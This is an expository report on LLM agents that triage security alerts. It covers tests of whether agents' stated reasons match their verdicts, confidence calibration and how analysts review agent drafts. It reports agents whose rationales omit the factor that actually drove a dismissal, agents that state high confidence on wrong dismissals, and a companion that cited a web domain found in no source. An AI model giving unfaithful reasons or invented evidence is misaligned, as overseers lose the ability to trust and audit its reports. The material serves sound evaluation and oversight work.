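Sufficiency should be near zero, because the cited evidence alone should be enough for the verdict, and comprehensiveness should be large, because the score should fall when that evidence is removed. An explanation that cites the whole input always passes the sufficiency test, which is one reason to keep the evidence short.

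Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, applied both tests to security data. The data were messages in Modbus, a protocol that power equipment uses to exchange measurements and commands. Software reduced each message to a short string of fields, including its direction, function code, length and the time since the previous message. GPT-4o labeled each string "normal" or "critical" with about 98% accuracy on two public datasets.

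In a second call, the same model received the string and the label, copied out the fields that supported the label, and suggested one change that should reverse it. The researchers ran the classifier again on the cited fields alone, on the string without those fields, and on the string with the suggested change. For the main deletion result, they counted only changes of label because the model's confidence scores were uncalibrated.

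| Test | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Every cited field is an exact copy from the input | 100% |
| With only the cited fields, same label and no lower confidence | 95.64% |
| Without the cited fields, the label changes | 73.15% |
| The same, for "critical" labels only | 95.27% |
| The same, for "normal" labels only | 44.19% |
| The model's own suggested change reverses the label | 23.43% |

The first row is the exact-quotation check applied to every citation. A program that copied fields at random would also score 100%, since anything it copied would be in the input. An exact quotation shows that the text came from the input, but not that it affected the verdict. The quotations in this study can't have caused the labels, because the model chose them in a separate call after the label was fixed.

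The deletion results are better evidence. The cited fields clearly mattered for "critical" labels. But more than half of the "normal" labels, which correspond to dismissals, stayed the same after the cited fields were deleted, possibly because the remaining fields also looked harmless.

Even the changed labels need some caution, because the classifier's prompt says to treat undefined function codes as critical. A "normal" message could therefore become "critical" simply because the function code was missing. The study doesn't report results for deleting the same number of uncited fields, which would have helped to separate the effect of missing data from the effect of losing the cited evidence. Kong and colleagues describe the result as evidence that the fields are relevant to the decision, not as a full explanation for people.

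Deletion can also miss a cause when another one could produce the same verdict alone. Suppose the management agent and the "low" label are each enough for a benign verdict on WS-14. Removing only one leaves the verdict unchanged, so neither appears to have mattered. The engineer would have to change both at once to see their effect.

### Letting a fixed rule compute the verdict

Instead of testing whether the stated reasons drove the verdict, designers can build a system in which they must. Choi (2026), in *MARS*, does this for malware, where the model has to judge a program file. The model doesn't give a verdict. It lists claims about the file, assigns each claim to one of eleven categories and rates its severity from 1 to 5. A fixed formula then adds up the claims:

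$$S = \sum_{c} w_{\text{type}(c)} \cdot m(\text{severity}(c)).$$

The weight $w$ depends on the category. The multiplier $m$ is 0.55, 0.75, 1.0, 1.25 or 1.5 for ratings of 1 to 5. A file is benign if its total is below a threshold $t$, suspicious from $t$ up to $2t$, and malicious from $2t$ upward.

MARS doesn't handle SOC alerts, but the same formula could work for WS-14. The weights below are Choi's, and the claims, ratings and threshold of 0.4 are invented.

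| Claim | Category | Weight | Rating | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The command was encoded | Obfuscation | 1.2 | 3 | 1.2 |
| WS-14 connected to an outside address | Network indicator | 1.0 | 2 | 0.75 |
| A management agent launched the command | Benign indicator | −1.5 | 3 | −1.5 |
| Maintenance was scheduled | Benign indicator | −1.5 | 4 | −1.875 |
| **Total** | | | | **−1.425** |

The verdict is benign. If a reviewer deletes the maintenance claim, which no record supports, the total rises to 0.45 and the verdict becomes suspicious. The reviewer can therefore tell, without experimenting on the model, that this claim decided the case.

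The guarantee covers only the step from the claims to the verdict. Anyone with the stored claims and the rule can repeat the calculation, even years later. Choi recomputed 9,456 archived labels and matched all of them, including 2,366 from two models that their provider had since withdrawn. Reviewers can also apply a different rule to the same claims. When Choi applied the scoring rule that MARS normally uses in deployment, only 49.5% of the labels stayed the same, so the choice of rule needs its own justification.

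Choi didn't have experts check whether the claims are true. MARS has an optional second pass in which a model of the same family judges whether the evidence supports each claim, but in the tested version these judgments didn't affect the score. The claims may also differ from run to run. In every comparison across ten repeated runs on 59 files with three models, asking the model directly for a verdict gave more consistent decisions about whether to raise an alert.

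The record may not show why the model made those claims and chose those ratings. A "low" severity label on the WS-14 alert could lead the model to omit the encoded command or rate the maintenance claim higher. The label would then influence the claims instead of the verdict, and the record still wouldn't mention the label.

The design also reduced accuracy. On 1,195 Windows and Linux files, direct verdicts were more accurate for all six models, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest gap, with 94.0% accuracy for direct verdicts and 73.1% with claims. Choosing the threshold using the correct answers didn't close the gap for any model. One of the withdrawn models did better with claims, so the result may not hold for every model.

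Part of the gap could come from clues that direct verdicts can use but that don't fit the list of claims. Choi found that Windows files could be classified with a balanced accuracy of 86.9% using only the type of processor they were built for. A model that relied on this clue could give many correct verdicts while citing suspicious functions or web addresses as the reasons. Processor type can't explain the whole gap, because direct verdicts were still more accurate on average among files built for the same type.

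A SOC that closes alerts automatically might accept some loss of accuracy in exchange for a verdict it can recompute. It could also check the direct verdict against the rule and send the alert to an analyst whenever the two disagree.

### The dispute over faithfulness

Some researchers doubt that faithfulness is the best measure of models' explanations of their own answers. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) call such explanations highly plausible and questionably faithful, but potentially highly actionable, meaning they can help people make decisions. The researchers point out that a model has no access to the process that produced its answer, and that asking for an explanation can change the answer.

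The main criticism of tests that edit a prompt to see whether the verdict changes is that the result can have other causes. A model may give different answers to the same prompt, so a changed verdict could be chance. It may also react to an edit as small as a deleted comma, rather than to the detail being tested. If researchers delete evidence, the model may answer from what it learned in training, or refuse because the text has become unnatural.

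Better experiments can reduce these problems. Repeating every version many times, as Matton and colleagues did when they collected 50 responses, gives an estimate of the random variation. Making a change that shouldn't matter, such as a new ticket number, measures the model's sensitivity to trivial edits. Replacing a value with another realistic one avoids some of the problems with deleting it. Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that if a model's answer doesn't depend on evidence its explanation cites, this is a sign of unfaithfulness.

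One proposal is to treat the explanation as an argument for a person to evaluate. A medical system, for example, could present the evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. This suits an analyst reviewing WS-14, who can check whether the records justify a benign verdict without knowing how the agent reached it.

If WS-14 turns out to have been under attack, an auditor has to find other alerts that the triage agent wrongly dismissed for the same reason. The auditor should reopen dismissals that involve the management agent if the parent process drove the verdict, or dismissals labeled "low" if the severity label did, and these may be completely different sets. A good argument for the original verdict doesn't help the auditor choose between them.

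The two sides are closer than they appear. Herrewijnen and colleagues write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon" and say that actionability complements faithfulness but doesn't replace it. They also accept that explanations alone aren't enough when a system makes high-stakes decisions without a person. Baker and colleagues, whose argument Young summarizes, take the middle position that reasoning can be useful for monitoring a model even if it doesn't exactly match the model's internal process. A SOC could use that reasoning to form suspicions, then test them by experiment.

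### A test on a SOC's own alerts

A SOC can run such an experiment without access to the model's internals, as long as it can submit altered alerts and record the answers. It could proceed as follows:

1. **Choose the alerts.** Take perhaps 50 that the agent dismissed, and add some from known attacks or exercises.
2. **List possible influences.** These include the severity label, the host name, the time, the alert's title, earlier analysts' comments and the facts that the rationales cite most often.
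3. **Save the evidence.** Store the search results and give the agent the same ones in every run, so that new log entries can't change the verdict.
4. **Repeat the original.** Run each unaltered alert 20 times to see how much the verdict varies by itself.
5. **Change one thing at a time.** Use realistic values and change them everywhere. A new host name has to appear in the alert and in every record, or the agent may react to the mismatch.
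6. **Include a control.** Change something irrelevant, such as the ticket number.
7. **Count verdicts and mentions.** Record how often the verdict changes, and how often the rationale gives the factor as a reason. Count mentions in the reasoning separately if the provider supplies it.

For WS-14, the results might look like this:

| Version | "Benign" verdicts in 20 runs | Rationales that cite the factor |
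|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | |
| New ticket number (control) | 17 | 0 |
| Host renamed | 18 | 0 |
| Severity label changed from "low" to "high" | 6 | 1 |
| Parent process changed to an email program | 16 | 19 |

These invented figures would show that the severity label had a large influence on the verdict and that the rationales almost never mentioned it. The rationales cited the parent process in nearly every run, although changing it had no clear effect. With 20 runs, a drop from 18 to 16 could easily be chance, so the SOC would need more runs or more alerts to rule out a small effect. It should also change the label and the parent process together, in case either one alone is enough for a benign verdict.

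Saved search results give the agent the same evidence in every run, but they hide one way the label could affect the verdict. A "low" label might lead the agent to search less and miss evidence. To test for this, the SOC can repeat some runs in a copy of its SIEM where the agent chooses its own searches, and compare the number of searches as well as the verdicts.

If a factor affects the verdict but shouldn't, the SOC can remove it from the prompt and rerun the test. If the factor is legitimate, the software can print it beside every verdict ("detector severity: low") so that analysts don't depend on the model to mention it. The test is worth repeating whenever the provider changes the model, since Young's acknowledgment rates differed widely between models.

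## Confidence scores

The verdict on WS-14 came with a confidence score of 0.92. The score is calibrated if about 92 of every 100 verdicts that receive it are right. This depends on how the system produced the score, and only a comparison of verdicts with outcomes can show whether it is calibrated. Even a calibrated score does not show whether the reasons the agent gave for its verdict are supported.

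### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one, which it writes as a number or a word such as "high". *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that this answer is only more text, because a model learns from its training data how people sound when they are sure, but not how often they are right when they sound that way. In an extreme example from Jérémy Canale's simulation study, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, small fine-tuned triage models gave a confidence of 0.9 with every answer because every answer in their training data had that score.

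Software can also read the score from token probabilities. Before a model writes each token, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. If the next token is the verdict, the probability of "benign" can serve as the score, provided the model's vendor releases it. This probability measures how likely that word is, given the preceding text.

This method fails when the model reasons before it answers. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026) describes the CrowdStrike system that reached 82.6% accuracy. Its reasoning could end with a sentence such as "Thus output malicious", which made "malicious" almost certain to come next, whether or not that verdict was right.

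A third method is to run the same alert several times and use the share of runs that agree as the confidence score. This measures how stable the verdict is, so a mistake the model makes every time gets a perfect score. At one stage of training, Khanna and colleagues had their model answer 2,048 alerts eight times each. On 5.4% of them, all eight answers were wrong. Agreement is even less informative when the randomness in the model's output is turned off. When Canale turned it off and triaged 169 alerts again, every verdict stayed the same. A majority vote over three runs also missed at least 40.4% of attack alerts in the benchmark by Tsegai and colleagues.

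The last method trains a separate classifier on earlier verdicts that people have marked right or wrong, then uses it to estimate the probability that a new verdict is right. The classifier can learn only from mistakes that somebody found, and its estimates can become less accurate as the alerts change.

### Calibration, ECE and the Brier score

A score is calibrated if, among all verdicts with confidence $c$, the share that is right equals $c$. Two measures are common. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the $N$ verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The Brier score averages the squared error of the individual verdicts:

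$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|, \qquad \mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} (c_j - z_j)^2 .$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of verdicts in bin $b$, $\mathrm{acc}_b$ is the share of those verdicts that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ is their average confidence. For verdict $j$, $c_j$ is the confidence, and $z_j$ is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The best value for both measures is zero.

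Suppose an agent gives ten verdicts, five at 0.9 and five at 0.5:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.10. The squared error is 0.01 for each verdict at 0.9 and 0.25 for each verdict at 0.5, so the Brier score is (5 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.25) / 10 = 0.13.

Suppose the agent had instead given all ten verdicts a confidence of 0.7. Seven of the ten are right, so the ECE falls to zero, but the confidence score no longer helps distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warns of this weakness. The Brier score reflects this loss, rising from 0.13 to 0.21. A vendor that reports only a low ECE has therefore not shown that its confidence scores are useful.

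### A calibrated score that misses most attacks

Because attacks are rare, they hardly affect an average over all alerts. Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts, 150 of them from attacks, and its agent either calls an alert benign with a confidence of 0.99 or leaves it undecided for an analyst:

| Agent's answer | Benign alerts | Attack alerts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Benign", confidence 0.99 | 8,910 | 90 | 9,000 |
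| Undecided | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

Of the agent's 9,000 benign verdicts, 8,910 (99%) are correct, so its 99% confidence score is perfectly calibrated. But the agent dismissed 90 of the 150 attack alerts (60%) with that same confidence.

Calibration also depends on how common attacks are. If there were five times as many attack alerts and the agent handled them the same way, it would dismiss 450 of them. Only about 95% of its benign verdicts would then be right, but the score would still be 0.99. A SOC that tests its agent on known attacks should therefore record what share the agent dismisses at each confidence level.

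### Measurements of stated confidence

Few studies have measured calibration on security tasks. In Canale's study, the closest to triage, the stated confidence of two Gemini models had Brier scores of 0.25 and 0.18 on simulated alerts. A model that always stated 50% confidence would also score 0.25.

*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) tested models' confidence in the security of generated code. The expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence was 0.456 to 0.481 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.408 to 0.421 for Qwen3-Coder-Next, and 0.247 to 0.263 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Changing the randomness of the output made little difference. These are older or smaller models, and judging code is a different task from judging alerts, but errors of this size would make a confidence threshold for closing alerts meaningless.

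Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, used token probabilities instead. They had models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral read 350 threat reports, averaging about 3,000 words, and extract facts such as the attacker's name and the vulnerabilities used. The models were overconfident and gave inconsistent answers when asked again. Adding examples to the prompt and fine-tuning only partly improved the results.

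Outside security, the reliability of models' confidence scores varies widely. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), the calibration error at the highest level of confidence was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude 4.5 Opus and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1, while some other models were usually off by 70 to 90 percentage points. In *Alvorada-Bench* (2025), which uses Brazilian university entrance exams, answers that models marked as having low uncertainty were right more than 90% of the time, and accuracy fell steadily as stated uncertainty rose.

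Results on harder or more unusual tasks are much worse. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open mathematical conjectures that it had at least an even chance of settling. Its average stated probability of success was 0.617, but its observed success rate was 0.103. The ECE was 0.513, about the same as the gap between those two figures, so nearly all the error was overconfidence. Letting the model choose the problems probably increased the error, since it would tend to pick those whose difficulty it had underestimated. An agent that closes alerts only when its confidence is high selects its own cases in a similar way.

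*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) compared six frontier models' confidence in their right and wrong answers. For five of the six, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed greatly between models, so a confidence score mainly indicated which model had answered.

A better model may not give better-calibrated confidence scores. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions, and the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped, but newer models weren't always better. Two models had better Brier scores than the human tester, while several did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports its actual chance of being right.

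A badly calibrated score can still contain information that software can recover. The usual method is to replace each stated confidence with the share of past verdicts at that confidence that were right. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), such a correction reduced the expected calibration error of stated confidence from 0.16–0.27 to 0.005–0.032. Before correction, stated confidence was also less well calibrated than adjusted token probabilities, which had an error of 0.03–0.11.

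A SOC could make the same correction with its own closed alerts, but it would need reliable labels for them, and a dismissed attack that nobody discovered would count as a correct verdict. The correction also does not help with a model that always gives 0.9. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) notes that calibration may transfer poorly to specialized fields and that a provider's update can change it, so the SOC would have to repeat the correction whenever the model changes.

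### A second model that scores the verdict

Khanna and colleagues trained a separate classifier to score confidence because the token probabilities of their reasoning model were useless for this. They had the triage model answer each of 388,336 past alerts four times and marked every answer right or wrong against an analyst's label. They then trained the classifier, a second language model, to read the alert, the reasoning and the verdict, and to answer "correct" or "incorrect". The confidence score was the relative probability the classifier gave those two words.

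Without the training, the second model scored everything close to 0.731, and no benign verdict reached the level required for automatic closing.

The SOC's analysts were comfortable with closing alerts automatically if 98% of the closed alerts were benign. The researchers chose a score threshold that met this target on two weeks of alerts, then applied it to the following week. For comparison, they trained a model to give a verdict without reasoning and used its token probability as the score.

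| System | Closed alerts that were benign, first two weeks | Closed alerts that were benign, third week | Benign alerts closed, third week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only, token probability | 98.9% | 98.3% | 21.8% |
| Reasoning and trained classifier | 98.0% | 90.8% | 64.8% |

The paper emphasizes the rise from 21.8% to 64.8%, but the two systems made errors at very different rates. For every 1,000 benign alerts in the third week, the simpler system would have closed 218, along with about 4 malicious ones, while the new system would have closed 648, along with about 66 malicious ones. To compare the systems fairly, the researchers would have to raise the new system's threshold until it met the 98% target again, then count the benign alerts it still closed.

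Khanna and colleagues attribute the drop to the triage model's lower accuracy on the new week and recommend continued monitoring and recalibration. Malicious verdicts remained much more accurate, with 98.9% correct in the third week. The score was therefore least dependable for dismissals, which people are least likely to review.

### Closing alerts by score

Canale's study, a single-author preprint from November 2026, shows what can happen when software acts on stated confidence. The alerts came from a simulated company modeled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. An earlier stage combined signals from 35 log sources into alerts, and a language model reviewed each one. In the basic setup, the software closed an alert if the model judged it benign with a confidence of at least 0.7. A stricter fixed policy required a confidence of at least 0.9 and a risk score below 0.9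 from the earlier stage.

The main two-day simulation contained 73 attack cases, and the earlier stage had detected 39 of them. One attack can raise several alerts, so Canale counted a case as lost only if no alert for it remained.

| Setup | Attack alerts closed | Detected attack cases lost | False positives per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No language model | – | – | 32.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, 0.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 | 2.7 |
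| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, stricter policy | 17 of 59 | 11 of 39 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 4, 0.7 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 | 3.3 |

At the 0.7 threshold, the models removed about 90% of the false positives but also 31% to 44% of the detected attack cases. The stricter policy saved six of the 17 cases that flash-lite had lost, but it still closed 17 attack alerts, all of which flash-lite had called benign with a confidence of at least 0.9. The WS-14 verdict, with a confidence of 0.92, would also have met both thresholds.

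Canale then built a complete pipeline that limits in advance which alerts the model can close. Alerts with rare, severe signals or a risk score of at least 0.9 go straight to analysts. The model can close other alerts only if its confidence is at least 0.9. Over three simulated two-day periods, the detection stage found 127 of 209 attack cases. These rules sent 102 of the 127 to analysts, leaving 25 that the model could wrongly close.

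| Model at the end of the pipeline | Cases lost, of 25 | False positives per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.8 |
| Gemini 4 | 0 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 1 | 11.1 |
| Small model, one round of training on labeled alerts | 15 | 2.2 |
| The same, followed by reinforcement learning | 4 | 7.5 |
| Small model, two rounds of training on labeled alerts | 0 | 10.2 |

The small models output a confidence score of 0.9 every time, so the confidence threshold never blocked their verdicts. The version with two rounds of training lost no cases because it closed few alerts. Canale suggests calculating confidence from something other than the model's text, such as the probability the model assigns to its verdict, but didn't test this.

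Gemini 4's perfect result doesn't mean its verdicts were reliable. It closed 109 alerts that contained attack events, and the result was still perfect only because each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. Better detection before the model also helped. In one simulated period, Gemini 4 kept 37% of the attacks with a simple detection stage and 67% with the complete pipeline's detection stage. The rule on confidence and risk kept four more attacks over the three periods and added 2.5 false positives a day.

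On three fresh simulations, the same pipeline with Gemini 4 lost four attacks. Its detection stage found 88% of the attacks whose types Canale had used to tune its rules, but only 17% of the attacks of other types. The simulated company had 200 employees and suffered about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real one would. The study is good evidence that a high stated confidence can accompany a wrong dismissal, but its percentages may not apply to a working SOC. AIDA, the agent by Tsegai and colleagues, instead requires stronger evidence before a dismissal.

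### Thresholds and the cost of errors

The right threshold depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a needless escalation. Let $p$ be a calibrated probability that an alert comes from an attack, $C_{FN}$ the cost of missing an attack and $C_{FP}$ the cost of a needless escalation. Closing the alert has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$, and escalating it has one of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. Escalation is cheaper when

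$$p \ge t^* = \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}} .$$

In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) use this formula and count a missed attack as ten times as bad as a needless escalation. The threshold is then 1/11, or 0.0909, so an agent should close an alert only if it is more than about 91% sure that the alert is benign. Closing alerts at 0.7 confidence makes sense only if a missed attack is at most 2.3 times as bad as a needless escalation, and closing them at 0.9 only if it is at most nine times as bad. At a ratio of 100, the agent would need more than 99% confidence.

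Training can build in a threshold that nobody chose. Canale's reinforcement learning gave the small model 1 point for closing a benign alert, −1 for closing an attack, 0.5 for sending an attack to review, and 0 for sending a benign alert to review. If an alert has probability $p$ of being an attack, closing it scores $1 - 2p$ on average and sending it to review scores $0.5p$, so closing scores higher whenever $p$ is below 40%. In all six training runs, the share of alerts the model closed from attack types it had not trained on rose, from 36% to between 43% and 86%. Canale presents the reward as only a possible explanation, because raising the penalty for closing an attack fivefold gave mixed results.

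Chowdhury and Tanvir propose that a SOC's display should show a calibrated probability, a level of uncertainty and a recommendation based on the cost threshold. They tested this in a simulation without language models or analysts. Two conventional classifiers scored network flows from a public dataset, and each of three displays was represented by a fixed rule for escalating alerts.

| Classifier and rule | Missed attacks | Needless escalations | Total cost |
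|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, uncalibrated score of at least 0.5 | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression, uncalibrated score of at least 0.7 | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression, calibrated score of at least 0.0909 | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest, uncalibrated score of at least 0.5 | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest, uncalibrated score of at least 0.7 | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
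| Random forest, calibrated score of at least 0.0909 | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The proposed rule had by far the lowest cost, but it changed both the calibration and the threshold. Much of the gain may come from the lower threshold alone, because a rule that escalates more alerts misses fewer attacks. The paper also attributes some of the gain to a safety rule that escalates uncertain alerts, those with a probability between 0.45 and 0.55. That rule can't have had any effect, because those alerts are already above the escalation threshold of 0.0909.

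The 0.7 rule represents analysts who see an uncalibrated score, on the assumption that they escalate only when it is high. Chowdhury and Tanvir propose testing the displays on 25 students and 15 practitioners in future work.

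## How explanations change analysts' review

The explanation attached to a triage agent's verdict can make it easier or harder for an analyst to catch the agent's mistakes. Field studies describe how SOC analysts use such explanations, and experiments measure how often lay people accept wrong answers. None of these studies measured how often SOC analysts notice that an agent has wrongly dismissed an attack.

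### Analysts without an agent

The twelve analysts in the study by Moosmann and colleagues judged six real cases from their own SOC without any AI. They had 30 minutes in total. For each case they decided whether the alarm was true or false and wrote down why, which gave 72 decisions:

| Decision | Explanation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 22 |
| Right | Wrong or vague | 35 |
| Right | None | 3 |
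| Wrong or missing | Not counted | 12 |

The analysts were right in 60 of 72 decisions (83%), and 22 of their explanations were right. The paper gives three different percentages for those 22 explanations. The 39% in its abstract matches 22 of the 57 explanations that analysts wrote for right decisions. The share is 37% if it is taken out of all 60 right decisions, and 31% out of all 72 decisions.

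The results differed widely between cases:

| Case | Right decisions, of 12 | Right explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own vulnerability scan | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' network traffic | 11 | 1 |
| Contact with an attacker's control server | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity check | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated Wi-Fi transmissions | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious PowerShell script | 10 | 4 |

The last column adds up to 23 rather than 22, a small inconsistency in the paper. The paper is also unclear about the connectivity check. It lists the case as a false positive, but a footnote says the machine should never have produced this traffic.

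Eleven analysts recognized the developers' traffic as harmless, but only one could say why. Some of the others said it had felt normal. On the PowerShell case, several wrote that the security software had recognized the file as malicious, which is true of every alert from that software. Analysts often complained of missing information, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the asset database. Neither experience nor confidence predicted who would explain a case well.

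Some analysts may have known the cause but described it badly because they had only about five minutes per case. But an analyst who decides by feel has no cause in mind to compare with the agent's. On WS-14, such a reviewer might agree with "benign" and also accept "scheduled maintenance" as the cause. Analysts did best on the vulnerability scan, where a single entry in the asset database was enough to decide the case. A rationale that cites such an entry could help a reviewer a lot.

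### What analysts say they want

For *Too Much to Trust?* (2025), Rastogi, Pant and colleagues surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24 over three months. They report that participants were consistently willing to accept less accurate output if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence.

Participants saw example dashboards and explanations and said what they would do, but the researchers didn't count how many wrong outputs they accepted. One interviewee thought that extra information that was 60% accurate would still save time in about 60% of cases, and that analysts would learn from experience when to doubt it. However, analysts can't learn from wrong dismissals that nobody discovers.

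During triage, interviewees wanted indicators of an attack and clear next steps, and some ignored long explanations. They also wanted to know what a figure such as 92% confidence was based on, such as particular logs or past incidents. The analysts who saw SHAP and LIME tables in the Norwegian interviews had asked for similar context.

Rastogi and colleagues' interviews suggest a curve in which trust rises with a moderate amount of detail and falls when there is too much. They rated interviewees' statements for trust and for detail, then averaged the ratings. The curve therefore describes opinions, and the level of detail that earns the most trust could also be the most effective at persuading analysts to accept a wrong verdict.

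One paper proposes CORTEX, a framework that shows a short summary first and more detail on request. It is unrelated to the multi-agent triage system of the same name. In a simulated SOC, analysts took an average of 3.3 minutes per alert with the framework and 4.1 minutes with basic explanations. Their trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time, up from 64%, but this match helps only if the model's confidence is calibrated. The paper doesn't report how many analysts took part or how often they were right.

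### A triage companion in a university SOC

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) observed what analysts did with an agent's explanations in daily work. Two doctoral students spent 14 months as tier-1 analysts in a university SOC and built a triage agent, which they call a companion. Other experienced analysts could use it during the last four months. The agent reads a ticket, searches the logs, looks up suspicious addresses and drafts a report with evidence, an assessment and a recommendation. The analyst then edits or replaces the draft and closes the ticket.

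The researchers compared the companion's drafts with the reports that analysts filed on 108 tickets. Six analysts took part, and three of them handled 100 of the tickets.

| Part of the draft | Tickets where the analyst kept it |
|---|---|
| Text, in whole or in part | 98 (91%) |
| Verdict | 72 (67%) |
| Recommendation | 74 (69%) |

Analysts kept the draft text word for word on 35 tickets. The median similarity between draft and final report was 96.7%. Even a report written from scratch scores about 50%, because it mentions the same machines and addresses. Most scores were close to one of these two values, so analysts tended to keep a draft nearly unchanged or rewrite it from scratch.

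Many analysts who rejected the companion's advice still kept its evidence. On 34 tickets, they removed the recommended action and filed the report as requiring no action, but the median similarity was still 94.2%.

### Screenshots and report formats

Banstola and colleagues name ease of checking as the key to adoption. The first version of the companion reported its lookup results as text. The text was correct, but analysts wouldn't rely on it, and one insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. The researchers then added software that opens the web page behind each lookup and attaches a screenshot to the draft. The language model could produce only text, so it couldn't have invented the screenshot. Analysts were also used to putting such screenshots in their own reports.

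Analysts used the companion on only three tickets in the four weeks before this change and on 105 afterward. They kept at least some of the screenshots on 95 of those 105 tickets. By the last four weeks of the deployment, the companion was handling 47.9% of the SOC's tickets. Median similarity rose from 50.0% to 96.7%, but three tickets are too few for a fair comparison. Analysts might also have used the companion more as they got to know it.

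A screenshot can prove what a page displayed, but not that the page is relevant to the alert. In one alert, a Windows machine had contacted a service for looking up its public IP address. Some malware uses such services, and the alert linked to a VirusTotal page about one example as background reading. The companion treated that malware as if it were on the machine, looked it up and drafted a verdict of "malicious". A screenshot of the VirusTotal page would have been genuine but irrelevant to the alert. The analyst closed the ticket as benign.

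Analysts could also rewrite the companion's instructions, including the order of its searches and the layout of its reports. Similarity depended strongly on which instructions they used:

| Instructions | Tickets | Median similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 38 | 69.8% |
| Revised by the researchers | 15 | 94.2% |
| Written by an analyst | 55 | 98.2% |

The researchers changed only the report's layout, and the companion followed the same procedure with the same tools as before. The groups contain different tickets and come from partly different periods, so layout may not explain the whole difference. Still, analysts seem to reuse far more of a report when it is laid out the way they want.

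### Why reuse doesn't show that analysts caught errors

High reuse can occur with careful review or with none, because an analyst who accepts a draft files the same report whether or not they checked its claims. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts were not independent judges of accuracy, because they had read the companion's reasoning before deciding. Nobody else reinvestigated the tickets.

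The analysts did catch some errors. On one ticket, the companion named a suspicious web domain that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result, and the analyst found this out by asking where the domain had come from. Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou describe another case, from an earlier test of the companion, in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*. An alert warned of a possible database attack that used a "REVERSE" command, and the companion called it malicious. The analyst told it to examine the traffic, which was a request for an image with "Reverse(1)" in its file name.

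These examples don't show how many errors went unnoticed. In the later study, analysts sent the companion a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets. They could also inspect its searches and results on screen, but the paper doesn't report how often they did.

The changes that analysts made to verdicts are more revealing. The paper's counts work out as follows:

| Companion's verdict | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious |
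|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts accepted all 38 benign verdicts, so the study contains no example of an analyst overturning a wrong benign verdict. All 38 may have been right. Of the 36 verdicts analysts changed, they made 34 less serious and only two more serious.

Local knowledge explains many of the changes. Fifteen of the 26 uncertain alerts that analysts closed as benign came from one rule, which detects a type of tunnel that hides where traffic goes. Students at this university run their own devices and often set up such tunnels, so a benign verdict is reasonable. But this doesn't show that a student set up the tunnel in any particular case.

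The analysts had at least six months' experience, and the SOC hadn't officially approved the companion, so they used it at their own risk. They may have been more careful than analysts would be with an approved product. The researchers want to know whether trust would change after official approval.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Controlled experiments can measure how many people accept wrong answers, because the researchers know which answers are wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran one with 308 US adults in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

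| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
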